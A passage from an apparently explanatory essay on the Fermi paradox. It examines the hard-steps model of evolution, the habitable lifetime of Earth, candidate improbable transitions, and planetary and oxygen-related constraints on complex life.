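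Carter considered how long evolution would typically take to produce intelligence on a planet that stayed habitable forever. If the typical time were much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, intelligence should have appeared on Earth long ago, and Carter could think of no reason for the delay. If it were about the same as the Sun's lifetime, two unrelated quantities would happen to match, which he was willing to consider only if the alternatives failed. The remaining possibility is that the typical time is much longer, so most planets never produce intelligence before their star burns out. A few do by luck, but most of these only just in time, so their inhabitants should find, as we do, that evolution used up much of the available time.

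The claim that nothing could have delayed our evolution is the easiest part of this argument to attack. Carter estimated that natural selection could have produced humans tens of thousands of times faster if it had always favored changes in that direction, so selection itself is not too slow, but the environment may have changed too slowly. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) proposes that there were no hard steps, and that the Earth took billions of years to become fit for complex life.

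### Why hard steps come at roughly even intervals

Carter's model has n hard steps. In later versions they come in a fixed order, so that each becomes possible only when the one before it is complete, and then has a small constant chance λ of happening per unit of time. If each step's average waiting time, 1/λ, is much longer than t, the chance that all n steps are complete by time t is approximately

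λ_1 × λ_2 × … × λ_n × t^n / n!

With three steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by eight. Planets that complete the chain therefore tend to do so late in the habitable window. If the window has length W, then on those planets the expected date of step m, counted from the start of the window, is

m × W / (n + 1)

The same rule gives the average positions of n random points on a line, because they divide it into n + 1 pieces of equal average length. Three hard steps, for example, should come on average about a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way through the window, leaving a quarter of it after the last step. But with four steps in a window of 5.75 billion years, a typical step falls about a billion years before or after its average date.

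The formula for the dates of the steps does not include their difficulty. Hanson helped explain this by putting numbers to the example of the burglar who must pick a series of locks. The burglar has one hour to open five locks in order by trial and error. The locks have one, two, three, four and five dials, with ten numbers on each dial.

| Lock | Average time with no limit (hours) | Average time when the burglar succeeds (hours) |
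|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 dials | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 dials | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left over | – | 0.24 |

The burglar opens all five locks in about one attempt in 10,000. In successful attempts, the easy locks take about their usual time, but the ten-hour lock and the hundred-hour lock each take about 14 minutes, and about 14 minutes are left at the end. Replacing the five-dial lock with an eight-dial lock would make success a thousand times rarer, but a burglar who succeeded would still have spent about 14 minutes on the eight-dial lock.

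This happens because a hard lock has about the same small chance of opening in any given minute of the hour. Among burglars who succeed, every way of dividing the time among the hard locks is then about equally likely. Making one lock harder therefore means fewer burglars succeed, but it hardly changes how long the successful ones spend on that lock.

### How many steps there were

If humanity has just completed the last of n hard steps, the expected time used is n/(n + 1) of the habitable window, with 1/(n + 1) remaining. Dividing the time used by the time remaining gives a rough estimate of n. Carter assumed that the Earth would stay habitable for as long as the Sun burned hydrogen, which left about as much time as had already passed. He concluded that there had been only one or two hard steps.

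This surprised him, because the fossil record seemed to show dozens of important advances, such as the placenta. He saw two possible explanations. Perhaps most of these advances were unnecessary, and civilisation could just as well have arisen among egg-laying animals. Or perhaps the Earth would become uninhabitable long before the Sun's fuel ran out.

The Sun grows brighter as it ages, which warms the Earth. Warmer rocks weather faster, and weathering takes carbon dioxide out of the air. Plants may therefore run out of carbon dioxide before they overheat. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, trace estimates of how long plants will last back to 1982, when Lovelock and Whitfield estimated another 100 million years. In 1992 Caldeira and Kasting raised this to 900 million, because some plants can live on as little as 10 parts per million of carbon dioxide.

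Recent estimates are longer still. Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, argued that weathering depends only weakly on temperature. If so, carbon dioxide would stay high enough for land plants to survive until heat killed them, up to 1.86 billion years from now. Haqq-Misra and Wolf used a three-dimensional climate model, which warms less as the Sun brightens than the simpler models in most earlier studies. They estimated that plants could last 1.35 billion years if they need at least 10 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and up to 1.87 billion years if heat is the limit.

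If we count from the first oceans, about 4.4 billion years ago, these estimates imply very different numbers of steps:

| Estimate | Time remaining (billion years) | Time used ÷ time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Lovelock and Whitfield, 1982 | 0.1 | 44 |
| Carter, 1983 (the Sun's lifetime) | 5 | 0.9 |
| Caldeira and Kasting, 1992 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| Haqq-Misra and Wolf, carbon dioxide limit | 1.35 | 3.3 |
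| Haqq-Misra and Wolf, heat limit | 1.87 | 2.4 |

Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, accepted that only about a billion years remained and raised the estimate to between four and eight steps. The best fit was five if all happened on Earth, and six if life began on Mars. Graham and colleagues pointed out that the latest climate models lower the number again. These figures are imprecise because each relies on a single observed ratio. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite an analysis in which models with as many as twelve steps still fell within the 95% confidence range.

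The dates of earlier transitions narrow this somewhat. Hanson's count of seven to nine steps, about 0.3 billion years apart, implies the Earth has only about 0.3 billion years left. With eight steps, the chance of having at least 1.35 billion years left is about 12%, and of at least 1.87 billion about 6%. With five steps, these chances are 26% and 17%. McCabe and Lucas (2011), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Life in the Galaxy*, also found that seven steps fit the fossil dates badly, because the earliest transitions came much closer together than the later ones. They preferred fewer than seven, even if evolution had an extra 0.6 billion years on Mars.

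There may well be a hard step still ahead of us. Lingam and Loeb (2018), in *Role of stellar physics in regulating the critical steps for life*, suggest that if the Earth stays habitable for another two billion years, the best fit may be six steps with humans as the fifth. This seems doubtful, because even spacing arises from looking only at planets that completed all the steps needed for observers, and our existence does not guarantee that the Earth will ever complete a sixth. We can therefore infer little about a future step from the time remaining.

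### How slow the steps would have to be

A few hard steps do not by themselves explain the silence, because a step counts as hard even if its average waiting time is only a few times longer than the window. If all the steps are equally slow and the window is five billion years long, the formula for completing the chain gives the average waiting time each step would need to explain the silence. The table uses Totani's figures of 10^10 habitable planets in the galaxy and 10^21 in the observable universe.

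| Number of hard steps | Wait per step for one success in the galaxy (years) | Wait per step for one success in the observable universe (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 × 10^14 | 1 × 10^20 |
| 3 | 6 × 10^12 | 3 × 10^16 |
| 5 | 2 × 10^11 | 3 × 10^13 |

If evolution required five steps with an average wait of 200 billion years each, the galaxy would contain no more than about one civilisation. With only two steps, the average wait for each would have to be about 30,000 times the age of the universe to give the same result. Recent estimates of the number of steps are lower, so this explanation now requires each step to be less likely.

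Snyder-Beattie and colleagues examined how far the dates support such long waits. Most earlier writers had assumed that the steps were hard and estimated how many there were, but this team fixed the list of steps and estimated the waiting time for each. They dated the formation of the oceans to 4.2 to 4.4 billion years ago, the first traces of life to 3.5 to 4.1 billion years ago, and complex cells to 1.6 to 1.9 billion years ago. Clear evidence of sexual reproduction dates from 1.2 billion years ago, and intelligence is recent. They expected the Earth to stay fit for complex life for another 0.8 to 1.3 billion years.

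They gave each waiting time a log-uniform prior ranging from about five minutes, roughly how long the fastest bacteria take to divide, to 10^19 years. They then calculated how probable the observed dates were for each combination of waiting times, counting only planets where every step happened before the window closed.

With this correction, very long expected waits are not penalized, just as a burglar who succeeds in picking a lock takes no longer when the lock is harder. But very short expected waits are penalized, because a step that usually takes a million years should not have taken two billion.

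The results for three versions of the model are below. Each entry is the probability, given the dates, that an Earth-like planet's chance of producing intelligence in time is higher than the stated value.

| Steps in the model | Better than 1 in 100 | Better than 1 in 10^12 | Better than 1 in 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 2.6% | 25% | 68% |
| Life, complex cells, intelligence | 0.22% | 5.9% | 30% |
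| Life, complex cells, sex, intelligence | 0.03% | 1.4% | 11% |

In the three-step model, the prior probability that intelligence has a better than 1 in 100 chance of evolving is 27%. Taking the dates into account lowers it to about 0.2%. If life began 4.2 billion years ago and the window is 5.8 billion years long, it falls only to 0.6%, which hardly changes the conclusion.

Most of the apparent strength of these numbers as evidence that we are alone comes from the prior. The dates rule out fast steps, but they fit a wait of a trillion years as well as one of 10^19 years. The prior gives most of the remaining weight to the very long waits only because it includes so many factors of ten above a trillion. If no step could have an average wait of more than a trillion years, three steps would give each planet at least a 1 in 50 million chance of producing a civilisation, and we should expect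 at least about 200 civilisations from the galaxy's 10^10 habitable planets.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by lowering the limit. In the three-step model, they had to cap every wait at about 40 billion years to put even 10% of the weight on a better than 1 in 10 chance of intelligence, and at about 6 billion years to put half the weight there. They consider such caps unreasonably low, because a transition might depend on a rare combination of elements, as the first RNA copier does in Totani's calculation. This is a fair reason not to dismiss enormous waiting times, but it applies only where natural selection cannot favour partial combinations, and nobody knows how often that happens.

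They also allowed for the late arrival of oxygen. In this version, land vertebrates could not appear until oxygen reached high levels about 800 million years ago, and intelligence could not appear until land vertebrates had. Both transitions then look fairly quick, which shifts weight towards shorter waits, but more than 60% of the weight stays on waits so long that intelligence had less than a 1 in 10^12 chance of evolving.

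Adopting the self-indication assumption (SIA) changes the results much more. The calculations above treat our existence as uninformative, whereas SIA weights each set of waiting times by its chance of producing observers. Extremely long waits then lose nearly all their weight, and the same dates favour steps that reliably lead to intelligence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject SIA because it would also make us almost certain, before seeing any astronomical evidence, that the universe is enormous or infinite.

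### The main candidates

Since biologists and physicists cannot tell from dates how hard a step was, they look for other signs. Mills and colleagues describe the criteria that John Barrow and Frank Tipler proposed in 1986. A hard step should be essential for intelligence and should have happened only once. It should also involve many genes, because such a trait rarely disappears from a lineage without leaving traces. Eyes that form images do not qualify because they have evolved perhaps 40 times.

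In the lists that Mills and colleagues surveyed, the most popular candidates were the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 billion. Roughly even gaps fit the model, but Hanson calculated that the standard deviation of the gaps between hard steps should be at least 76% of their average, or about 0.64 billion years here. The candidates are more evenly spaced than random steps usually would be, perhaps because people chose them partly for their spacing.

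Oxygen-producing photosynthesis is one of the stronger candidates for an improbable step. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, notes that many bacteria use light for energy, but only cyanobacteria split water and release oxygen. To do this, they link two light-gathering systems that occur separately in other bacteria and add a catalyst found nowhere else. Plants and algae have the process because their ancestors took in cyanobacteria, or other cells that already contained them, not because it evolved again. Animals could not live on the modern Earth without the oxygen this process produces.

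The case that complex cells, or eukaryotes, were an improbable step rests more on how strange their origin looks. Eukaryotes keep their genes in a nucleus, and most get their energy from mitochondria, the descendants of bacteria that once lived inside another cell. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that cells normally need elaborate machinery to swallow other cells, and today only eukaryotes have it. The first host also took in large amounts of stray genetic material from the bacteria inside it, which would have disrupted its own genes. It had to evolve defences before harmful mutations drove its small population extinct.

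Watson is less sure that the origin of eukaryotes was improbable. Eukaryotes appeared fairly soon after oxygen built up in the air, so they may have been an almost inevitable response to it. There is also growing evidence that several mergers between cells contributed to their origin, which makes merging look less exceptional. If cells could already swallow other cells before these mergers, the mergers might be much easier to explain. Biologists still don't agree on how eukaryotes originated.

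Sex is another possible step. Carter counted it separately, dating it to about 1.2 billion years ago. He suggested that it led to the late rise in oxygen by speeding up evolution and producing more varied organisms, some of which buried more carbon when they died, leaving oxygen in the air. However, sex may be as old as eukaryotes, in which case counting both as steps would count one transition twice.

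Multicellular life was probably not hard to evolve, since it arose more than 40 times, but animals might have been. They have far more types of cell than plants or algae do, and nearly all of those cells give up the ability to reproduce or feed themselves. Watson describes a proposal that severe ice ages helped animals evolve by splitting life into small, isolated groups, where cooperative cells could establish themselves without cheats invading from outside. If so, animals depended on an environmental accident as well as a biological one.

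### Intelligence and language

The biologist Ernst Mayr argued that intelligence must be improbable because only one of roughly 50 billion species on Earth had evolved it. Carl Sagan replied that many routes could lead to intelligence, which together could make it likely even if each was improbable. Watson partly agrees with Mayr and counts humans as a hard step, since there is no obvious reason a species capable of technology could not have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years.

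Large brains alone may not have been the obstacle. Hanson observed that brains have grown fairly steadily relative to bodies in both mammals and birds since the dinosaurs died out. If some hard step made large brains possible, it probably happened in the common ancestor of both groups at least 300 million years ago. He suggested that the last hard step might instead have been a capacity for language that mammals had and birds lacked.

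Unlike most animal signals, human language lets speakers combine words into phrases, put those phrases inside larger ones, and talk about absent or imaginary things. Some researchers think this ability arose suddenly, perhaps as a by-product of other changes. Others think it evolved gradually through natural selection, as the eye did. Only a sudden origin gives much support to the idea that language takes an enormous time to evolve. If each small improvement in communication helped its users, language could evolve without waiting for a rare combination of genes.

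Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, argue that language and the genetic code were the two main obstacles, and that they were hard to evolve for the same reason. A bottleneck in their sense requires symbols that stand for something and machinery that interprets them, and the symbols must help to specify that machinery. In a cell, for example, genes encode proteins, including some in the machinery that reads genes. Neither the code nor this machinery is much use without the other. Words and grammar likewise help a community only if its members interpret them the same way, and people learn to interpret language largely through language.

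Prokopenko and colleagues treat the origin of each code as a game in which senders and receivers do best if they settle on the same convention. There are vast numbers of possible conventions, copying errors keep disturbing them, and cheats can exploit them. The team suggests that the route to a shared code may pass through a saddle point. An evolving population might approach a shared code and then lose it, just as a marble rolling along the ridge of a saddle towards its middle can easily slip off to one side.

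This gives the two steps a common mechanism, which most lists of hard steps lack. But it is presented as a conjecture, and it doesn't provide an estimate of how long the steps would take. Even if the path is narrow, the chance of evolution following it need not be as low as one in 10^10 if populations get another opportunity every few thousand years.

The genetic code also seems to have appeared rather early to be one of only two hard steps. If humans completed the second step about now, the first was equally likely to come at any point in the previous 4.4 billion years. All known life shares essentially the same genetic code, so the code is at least as old as the last universal common ancestor. If that ancestor lived 4.2 billion years ago, the chance of the code appearing so early is about one in 20. The chance rises to about one in five if we rely only on undisputed fossils.

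Early steps can be both quick and hard. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) adds catastrophes to Carter's model. If disasters often wipe out fragile forms of life, all the steps needed to reach a hardier form must happen in the short interval between disasters. On the rare planets where this happens, several extremely improbable steps can fall close together. This applies to the genetic code and to other early transitions that Watson had excluded because they came in a cluster. Such a cluster no longer shows that most of its transitions were easy, so even spacing is a weaker test.

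### Delays between the steps

Watson's 2025 version of the model includes the time the planet takes to respond to each biological change. Cyanobacteria were probably producing oxygen about half a billion years before much of it stayed in the air. At first the oxygen reacted with gases and minerals at the Earth's surface. It could accumulate only after these had become sufficiently oxidised, about 2.45 billion years ago.

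Large animals appeared at least a billion years after eukaryotes did. In Watson's account, eukaryotes slowly diversified into algae and fungi, which colonised the land and sped up the weathering of rocks. Weathering removed carbon dioxide from the air and helped bring on global ice ages, after which animals spread. Geologists disagree about the cause of these ice ages, and some prefer explanations involving the breakup or position of continents.

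During such delays the next hard step cannot happen. If they add up to Δ, the expected date of the last of n steps becomes

(n × W + Δ) / (n + 1)

Watson assumed a window of about 5.7 billion years, with humans appearing 80% of the way through. The best fit is four steps if there are no delays, and between two and three if delays total 1.5 billion years. One of those two or three steps is the appearance of humans, so only one or two lie in the distant past. Watson's preferred candidates for these are oxygen-producing photosynthesis and complex cells.

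The longer habitable future that Haqq-Misra and Wolf calculate would reduce the estimated number of steps further. If we subtract 1.5 billion years from the 4.4 billion since the first oceans and divide by the time remaining, we get about 2.1 steps with their carbon dioxide limit and 1.6 with their heat limit. The scatter is wide enough to allow three or four. Still, a chain of two would need much slower steps than a chain of five to leave the galaxy empty, and the case for it depends more on biological evidence that those particular steps were improbable.

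### How biologists and astronomers could test the chain

As with the origin of life, the most direct evidence against a proposed hard step would be a second, independent example of it. If biologists found a second group of microbes that had independently evolved oxygen-producing photosynthesis, we could rule out extremely long waits for that step, though other steps in the chain might still be hard.

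Earlier fossils would weaken the case for improbable steps less than one might expect. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that even evidence of eukaryotes from three billion years ago would not exclude an average wait of more than a trillion years. For the origin of life, the evidence would have to show that life took only about five million years to arise. Evidence that the Earth will stay habitable far longer than scientists now think would weaken the case more, because humans would no longer seem to have appeared late in the planet's habitable period.

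Laboratory work could also settle individual cases. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that some puzzles about the origins of life and of complex cells can be explained only by a very rare accident. One is how early life evolved ways to correct copying errors before it could accurately copy the genes for doing so. If biologists find an easy route through each transition, the prediction fails, though not finding one would be weaker evidence for it.

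The hard-steps model also predicts that most observers should live around red dwarfs, small dim stars that can burn for about a trillion years, if planets there stay habitable that long. Such a planet would have a habitable window about 200 times as long as the Earth's. Since the chance of completing n hard steps in time t grows as t^n, the planet would be 40,000 times as likely as the Earth to produce intelligence if there are two steps, and 1.6 billion times as likely if there are four. Because we do not live around a red dwarf, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues infer that these planets are less suitable for intelligent life by a factor of more than 10,000.

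Waltham (2017) reached a similar conclusion in *Star Masses and Star-Planet Distances for Earth-like Habitability*. The paper assumes that the Earth is not a highly unusual inhabited planet, which implies that there is some problem with stars of less than about 0.65 times the Sun's mass. Tidal locking explained this well, while harmful radiation did not. A planet has to orbit close to a small star to be warm enough, and the star's gravity can then slow the planet's rotation until one side always faces the star. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019) likewise notes that, if evolution involves hard steps, we would be unlikely to orbit a yellow star unless tidally locked planets are uninhabitable.

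The size of this effect depends on which observers we compare ourselves with. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, so if we count only observers who have existed so far, a red dwarf planet has had at most about 13 billion habitable years, and its advantage with three steps is less than a factor of 20. The advantage reaches a factor of eight million only if we count everyone who will ever live, including those who arise later in the planet's trillion habitable years. So if climate models showed that red dwarf planets were perfectly suitable for complex life, we could give up either the hard steps or the assumption that we are typical of observers across the whole future.

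Watson's forecast for telescopes is easier to interpret. If life starts easily but oxygen-producing photosynthesis is a hard step, astronomers may find planets whose atmospheres resemble Earth's from before 2.45 billion years ago, when the air had almost no oxygen. They will probably find none that resemble Earth's later, oxygen-rich atmospheres. If there are no hard steps, most inhabited planets that stay habitable long enough should develop oxygen-rich atmospheres.

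Failing to find oxygen would tell astronomers little until they had identified many inhabited planets old enough to have it. A detection would also need checking, because oxygen can be released without life when sunlight acts on certain minerals or when hydrogen escapes from a planet's atmosphere. Watson therefore recommends looking for methane in the same air. Oxygen and methane destroy each other, so finding plenty of both would suggest that something keeps replacing them. Even one convincing case near the Sun would make it hard to argue that oxygen-producing photosynthesis is a very rare accident, though complex cells and language could still be.

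## Planets unfit for complex life, or slow to become fit

The main obstacle to complex life may be geological rather than biological. In *Rare Earth* (2000), the palaeontologist Peter Ward and the astronomer Donald Brownlee argued that microbes are probably common in the universe but animals very rare, because few planets maintain the conditions animals need for long enough. These conditions include plate tectonics, a large moon that steadies the planet's axis, a giant planet farther out that deflects comets, and a position in the galaxy with enough heavy elements and not too much radiation.

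Most of these are discrete steps in Hanson's sense. For example, a planet that forms without a large moon is unlikely to get one later. If the requirements are independent, their probabilities multiply. If there are ten requirements and one planet in ten meets each, we should expect about one suitable planet among the 10^10 habitable ones that Totani assumed for the galaxy. With 21 such requirements, we should expect about one in the observable universe.

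It is hard to show that animals needed all these things. Any observers will find that their planet has many peculiarities, whether or not these affected their evolution. Earth's large moon, for example, may not have been necessary for animals to evolve. This is why estimates of the share of inhabited planets with complex life differ so much. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found published figures ranging from very high to very low, with about 1% in between.

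### Oceans, continents and plate tectonics

Stern and Gerya (2024), in *The importance of continents, oceans and plate tectonics*, quantify part of the Rare Earth argument. The Earth's outer shell consists of moving plates, and old sea floor sinks back into the interior where plates meet. Mars and Venus each have a single unbroken shell. Stern and Gerya think the Earth did too for much of the middle of its history, and that modern plate tectonics began between about 1 billion and 540 million years ago, around the time animals appeared.

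Stern and Gerya argue that plate tectonics helped complex life evolve. Colliding plates raise mountains, and erosion washes phosphorus from the mountains into the sea, where it feeds algae and photosynthetic bacteria. These release oxygen, which can build up in the air if sediment buries their remains before they decay. Moving plates also break up habitats and create new ones, which helps new species form. Stern and Gerya add that a technological species needs dry land, because it is unlikely to master fire and electricity under water.

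They therefore replace f_i, the Drake equation's term for the share of inhabited planets that produce intelligence, with two factors. One is the share of habitable planets that have both oceans and continents. The other is the share of those where plate tectonics lasts at least 500 million years.

The estimate for oceans and continents depends on how much water a planet can have. Surface water makes up about 0.022% of the Earth's mass. With less than a third of that, the ridges where new sea floor forms would not be deep under water. Sea floor needs to take up water at these ridges to keep sinking steadily later. With over 1.2 times as much water as the Earth has, the sea would cover nearly all the land. An Earth-sized planet must therefore be between 0.007% and 0.027% water by mass. Models of planet formation allow up to 3.8%, and icy worlds such as Jupiter's moon Callisto may reach 55%.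 For planets of various sizes, Stern and Gerya divided the width of the permitted range by the width of the possible range and got values from 0.0002 to 0.01.

By one estimate, only a third of the range of stellar compositions in our galaxy would give planets sea floor dense enough to sink, as plate tectonics requires. About half of rocky planets are probably also too small, which gives an estimated upper limit of 0.17 for the share with plate tectonics.

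| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share with oceans and continents | 0.0002 | 0.01 |
| Share of those with lasting plate tectonics | under 0.17 | under 0.17 |
| Both | under 0.00003 | under 0.002 |
| Suitable planets in the galaxy, out of 10^10 | under 300,000 | under 20 million |
| Suitable planets in the observable universe, out of 10^21 | under 3 × 10^16 | under 2 × 10^18 |

Together, the two factors amount to a filter of about 3 to 4.5 orders of magnitude. Explaining an empty galaxy requires 10 orders of magnitude, and explaining an empty observable universe requires 21.

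Stern and Gerya nevertheless suggest that these factors may resolve the Fermi paradox. Using Drake's 1961 guesses for the other terms, they get an upper limit of between 0.006 and 100,000 communicating civilisations in the galaxy. (The lower figure should be 0.0006, because Drake's lowest guesses multiply to 20, not the 200 they give.) The low result assumes that civilisations broadcast for only a thousand years. So few civilisations broadcasting at once would explain a lack of radio signals, but the argument from settlement depends on how many civilisations have ever existed. The same low figures imply that up to 6,000 arose over ten billion years. For even a 5% chance that none of 6,000 expanded, each one's chance of expanding could be no more than about one in 2,000.

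The calculation also treats every water content up to the maximum as equally likely, so nearly all planets come out much wetter than the Earth. With a log-uniform prior between 0.008% and 3.8%, the range in the planet-formation models, about 20% of Earth-sized planets would have a suitable amount. The two factors together would then leave about one planet in 30. Simulations by Kimura and Ikoma give some independent support for Stern and Gerya's lower figure. Only 0.06% to 0.22% of the simulated planets, which orbited red dwarfs, had the right amount of water. The implications for planets around stars like the Sun are less clear.

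The history of plate tectonics is also disputed. According to Scientific American's *Could Plate Tectonics Crack Open Earth’s Deepest Mystery?*, there is no agreed starting date, though the period before 2.5 billion years ago looks promising. EarthByte's *Earth’s ‘boring billion years’ created the conditions for complex life* describes a reconstruction in which continents assembled and broke apart twice between 1.8 and 0.8 billion years ago, a period that includes Stern and Gerya's single-lid phase. If that is right, the start of plate tectonics can't explain why animals appeared when they did. Animals might still need moving plates, and the figure of 0.17 would still hold, because it depends on planets' composition and size. However, in some models, single-lid planets recycle carbon well enough to keep a stable climate, so one of the proposed benefits may not require moving plates.

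A planet may need both land and sea for life to begin and become complex. The review *Water Versus Land on Temperate Rocky Planets* notes that a planet without land has no ponds that repeatedly dry out and refill, which one theory of life's origin requires, and that a planet without oceans lacks the underwater vents that a rival theory requires. It also cites an estimate by Lingam and Loeb that evolution's major transitions are orders of magnitude less likely on all-land or all-ocean planets.

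### Why an innovation might appear only once

Mills and colleagues also emphasize planetary conditions, but they are much more optimistic about life's prospects once those conditions are right. They propose that none of the steps usually considered hard was improbable. Biologists suspect these steps were improbable largely because each seems to have happened only once, so Mills and colleagues begin with other possible explanations for this apparent uniqueness.

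Other lineages may have made the same innovation and died out. The chloroplasts of plants and algae descend from bacteria that another cell took in more than a billion years ago. The amoeba *Paulinella chromatophora* has photosynthetic structures that come from a different bacterium, which its ancestors took in only 90 to 140 million years ago. Biologists had long thought that such an event happened only once. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know about the second event.

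The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij found evidence in 2006 that such losses are common. Innovations that seem unique are significantly more likely to be over 540 million years old than innovations known to have evolved repeatedly. When several groups had independently evolved the same fairly recent innovation, half to three quarters of those with a fossil record contained five species or fewer, and groups that small can easily disappear without trace.

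Established organisms can also prevent newcomers from repeating an innovation. Bacteria have evolved at least two ways of living on light, one based on chlorophyll and the other on retinal, a relative of vitamin A. The chlorophyll system uses light more efficiently and the retinal system uses protein more efficiently, so neither can drive the other out. A third system would have to compete with both while it was still inefficient. Mills and colleagues suggest that the first bacteria to produce oxygen may have shut out later ones in the same way.

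A successful innovation may destroy the conditions that made it possible, which Schulze-Makuch and Bains call "pulling up the ladder". Life probably needed air without oxygen to get started, so once photosynthesis had filled the air with oxygen, life could no longer begin again in the open. Humans may have done something similar by driving the Neanderthals to extinction, though researchers still debate whether they did.

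These mechanisms make uniqueness much weaker evidence that a step was improbable, but they do not show that the steps were easy. An established group would block its rivals whether it had evolved within a million years or only by luck after three billion. *Paulinella* shows that cells can take in a photosynthetic bacterium more than once, but not that oxygen-producing photosynthesis could evolve more than once. Mills and colleagues therefore still need to explain why the steps took so long if they were easy.

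### Oxygen as a timer

Their explanation is that the Earth was not ready. Oxygen is the best example, because several of the proposed hard steps could not have happened without it:

| Step | Oxygen needed (% of present level) | When the air reliably had enough |
|---|---|---|
| Complex cells | 0.001–0.4 | By about 2.2 billion years ago |
| Animals | perhaps 0.1–1 | Disputed |
| Humans | 53–59 | About 0.4 billion years ago |
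| Open fires | 88 | About 0.4 billion years ago |

On these figures, humans could not have lived on Earth for the first 91% of its history, however quickly they evolved. The threshold for humans is based on the permanent settlements at the highest altitudes, so it applies to people whose ancestors evolved in modern air. An intelligent species that evolved with less oxygen might need less, but the low oxygen would still make it hard to light fires.

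Oxygen explains the earlier dates less well. The air had enough for complex cells by 2.2 billion years ago, but their earliest clear fossils are more than 500 million years younger. Animals may also have had enough oxygen for hundreds of millions of years before they appeared. In an experiment, clusters of yeast cells grew much larger with no oxygen, or with 72% of today's level, but stayed close to their original size at 27%. A low level of oxygen may therefore have held back large bodies, which could help explain the delay. But unlike yeast, the single-celled ancestors of animals probably had whip-like tails that could stir the water and bring in more oxygen.

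A lack of oxygen cannot have delayed the origin of life or of oxygen-producing photosynthesis. Mills and colleagues suggest that hot seas may have delayed photosynthesis, since the bacteria responsible cannot grow above about 73°C and some chemical evidence points to early seas above 70°C. Many climate modellers think the sea was already below 40°C. If so, the delay would need another explanation, such as a shortage of land or fresh water.

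### Carter's coincidence again

Carter asked why evolution should take about as long as the Sun keeps the Earth habitable. Mills and colleagues answer that humans appeared soon after the Earth became fit for them. That leaves open why the Earth took about 4.2 billion years to become fit when it will support life for only about 5.6 billion. The first period depends on photosynthesis, volcanic gases and the slow cooling of the Earth's interior, while the second depends mainly on the Sun growing brighter, so it isn't obvious why they should be similar.

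In 1999 the astrophysicist Mario Livio proposed that the time a planet takes to develop a protective ozone layer might be linked to how long it stays habitable, because its star's radiation could influence both. Ultraviolet light splits water vapour and slowly releases oxygen, the raw material for ozone. On Earth, though, photosynthesis has been the only significant source of oxygen.

Mills and colleagues suggest that other planets may become fit for complex life much faster than the Earth did, which would make the match here a coincidence, though not necessarily a very unlikely one. Suppose the time a planet takes has a log-uniform prior starting at ten million years. Among planets that become fit within 5.6 billion years, about one in 22 would take longer than 4.2 billion. If the process always takes at least a billion years, the figure is one in six. Such late timing is more likely with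 three hard steps, the last of which would fall in the final quarter of the habitable window 58% of the time. This counts somewhat against Mills and colleagues' suggestion, but not enough to rule it out.

Alternatively, most planets may take far longer to accumulate oxygen than they remain habitable. Observers would then arise only on planets where oxygen accumulated unusually fast, and usually not long before those planets became uninhabitable. This explains the coincidence as Carter did, except that the slow process is geological rather than evolutionary.

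### Whether the early filter disappears or moves

If life starts easily and oxygen builds up in time on most inhabited planets, there is no early filter. Suppose one in ten of the galaxy's 10^10 habitable planets has already produced something like humanity. For the galaxy to be silent, no more than about three in a billion of those civilisations can have expanded. Mills and colleagues do not explain this, beyond noting that most researchers who search for signals do not find the silence puzzling.

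Earth's history gives some reason to expect oxygen to build up eventually. Some estimates put the first lasting rise about 100,000 years after oxygen-producing photosynthesis evolved, and others put it hundreds of millions of years after, but in both cases it seems to have been only a matter of time. On a planet with a different mass or composition, volcanic gases and minerals might absorb oxygen as fast as organisms produced it, either indefinitely or until the planet was nearly uninhabitable. Mills and colleagues accept that if such planets are typical, the hard steps would still exist but would be geological.

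Geology alone is unlikely to explain an empty galaxy, because oxygen would have to fail to build up in time on all but one in 10^10 inhabited planets. Rates of volcanism and weathering probably differ by much smaller factors among planets broadly like the Earth, whereas a rare combination of genes can be improbable to almost any degree. Odds of one in 10^10 would require either many independent conditions, as Ward and Brownlee proposed, or an improbable biological step.

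Mills and colleagues present their account as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and do not claim to have refuted it. Watson, who adds environmental delays but keeps a few hard steps, agrees that the alternative is defensible. The tests Mills and colleagues propose include checking more closely whether each innovation was really unique and, if it was, whether competitors had blocked any repeats. They also suggest working out what temperature, acidity, saltiness, food supply and oxygen level each innovation required, then dating when the Earth first met all these conditions. If the conditions for complex cells had existed for a billion years before those cells evolved, the case for a hard step would be much stronger.

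### Evidence from other planets

The third test is to look at other planets. If Mills and colleagues are right, inhabited Earth-like planets should tend to have little oxygen when young and plenty when old. Watson expects almost none to have much oxygen at any age. If at least half of old inhabited planets have oxygen-rich air, the chance that the first five examined all lack it is at most 1 in 32.

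Astronomers are still trying to find out which rocky planets have air. Most of the ones they can study orbit red dwarfs, because a planet is easier to detect against a small, dim star. Red dwarfs, especially young ones, also give off a lot of X-rays and ultraviolet light, which can strip a planet's atmosphere. According to *Stellar impact on exoplanetary atmospheric evolution and habitability* (2026), planets in red dwarfs' habitable zones may have received doses of this radiation orders of magnitude higher than the Earth's. The "cosmic shoreline" is a proposed boundary between planets whose gravity is strong enough to keep their air despite this radiation and those that lose it.

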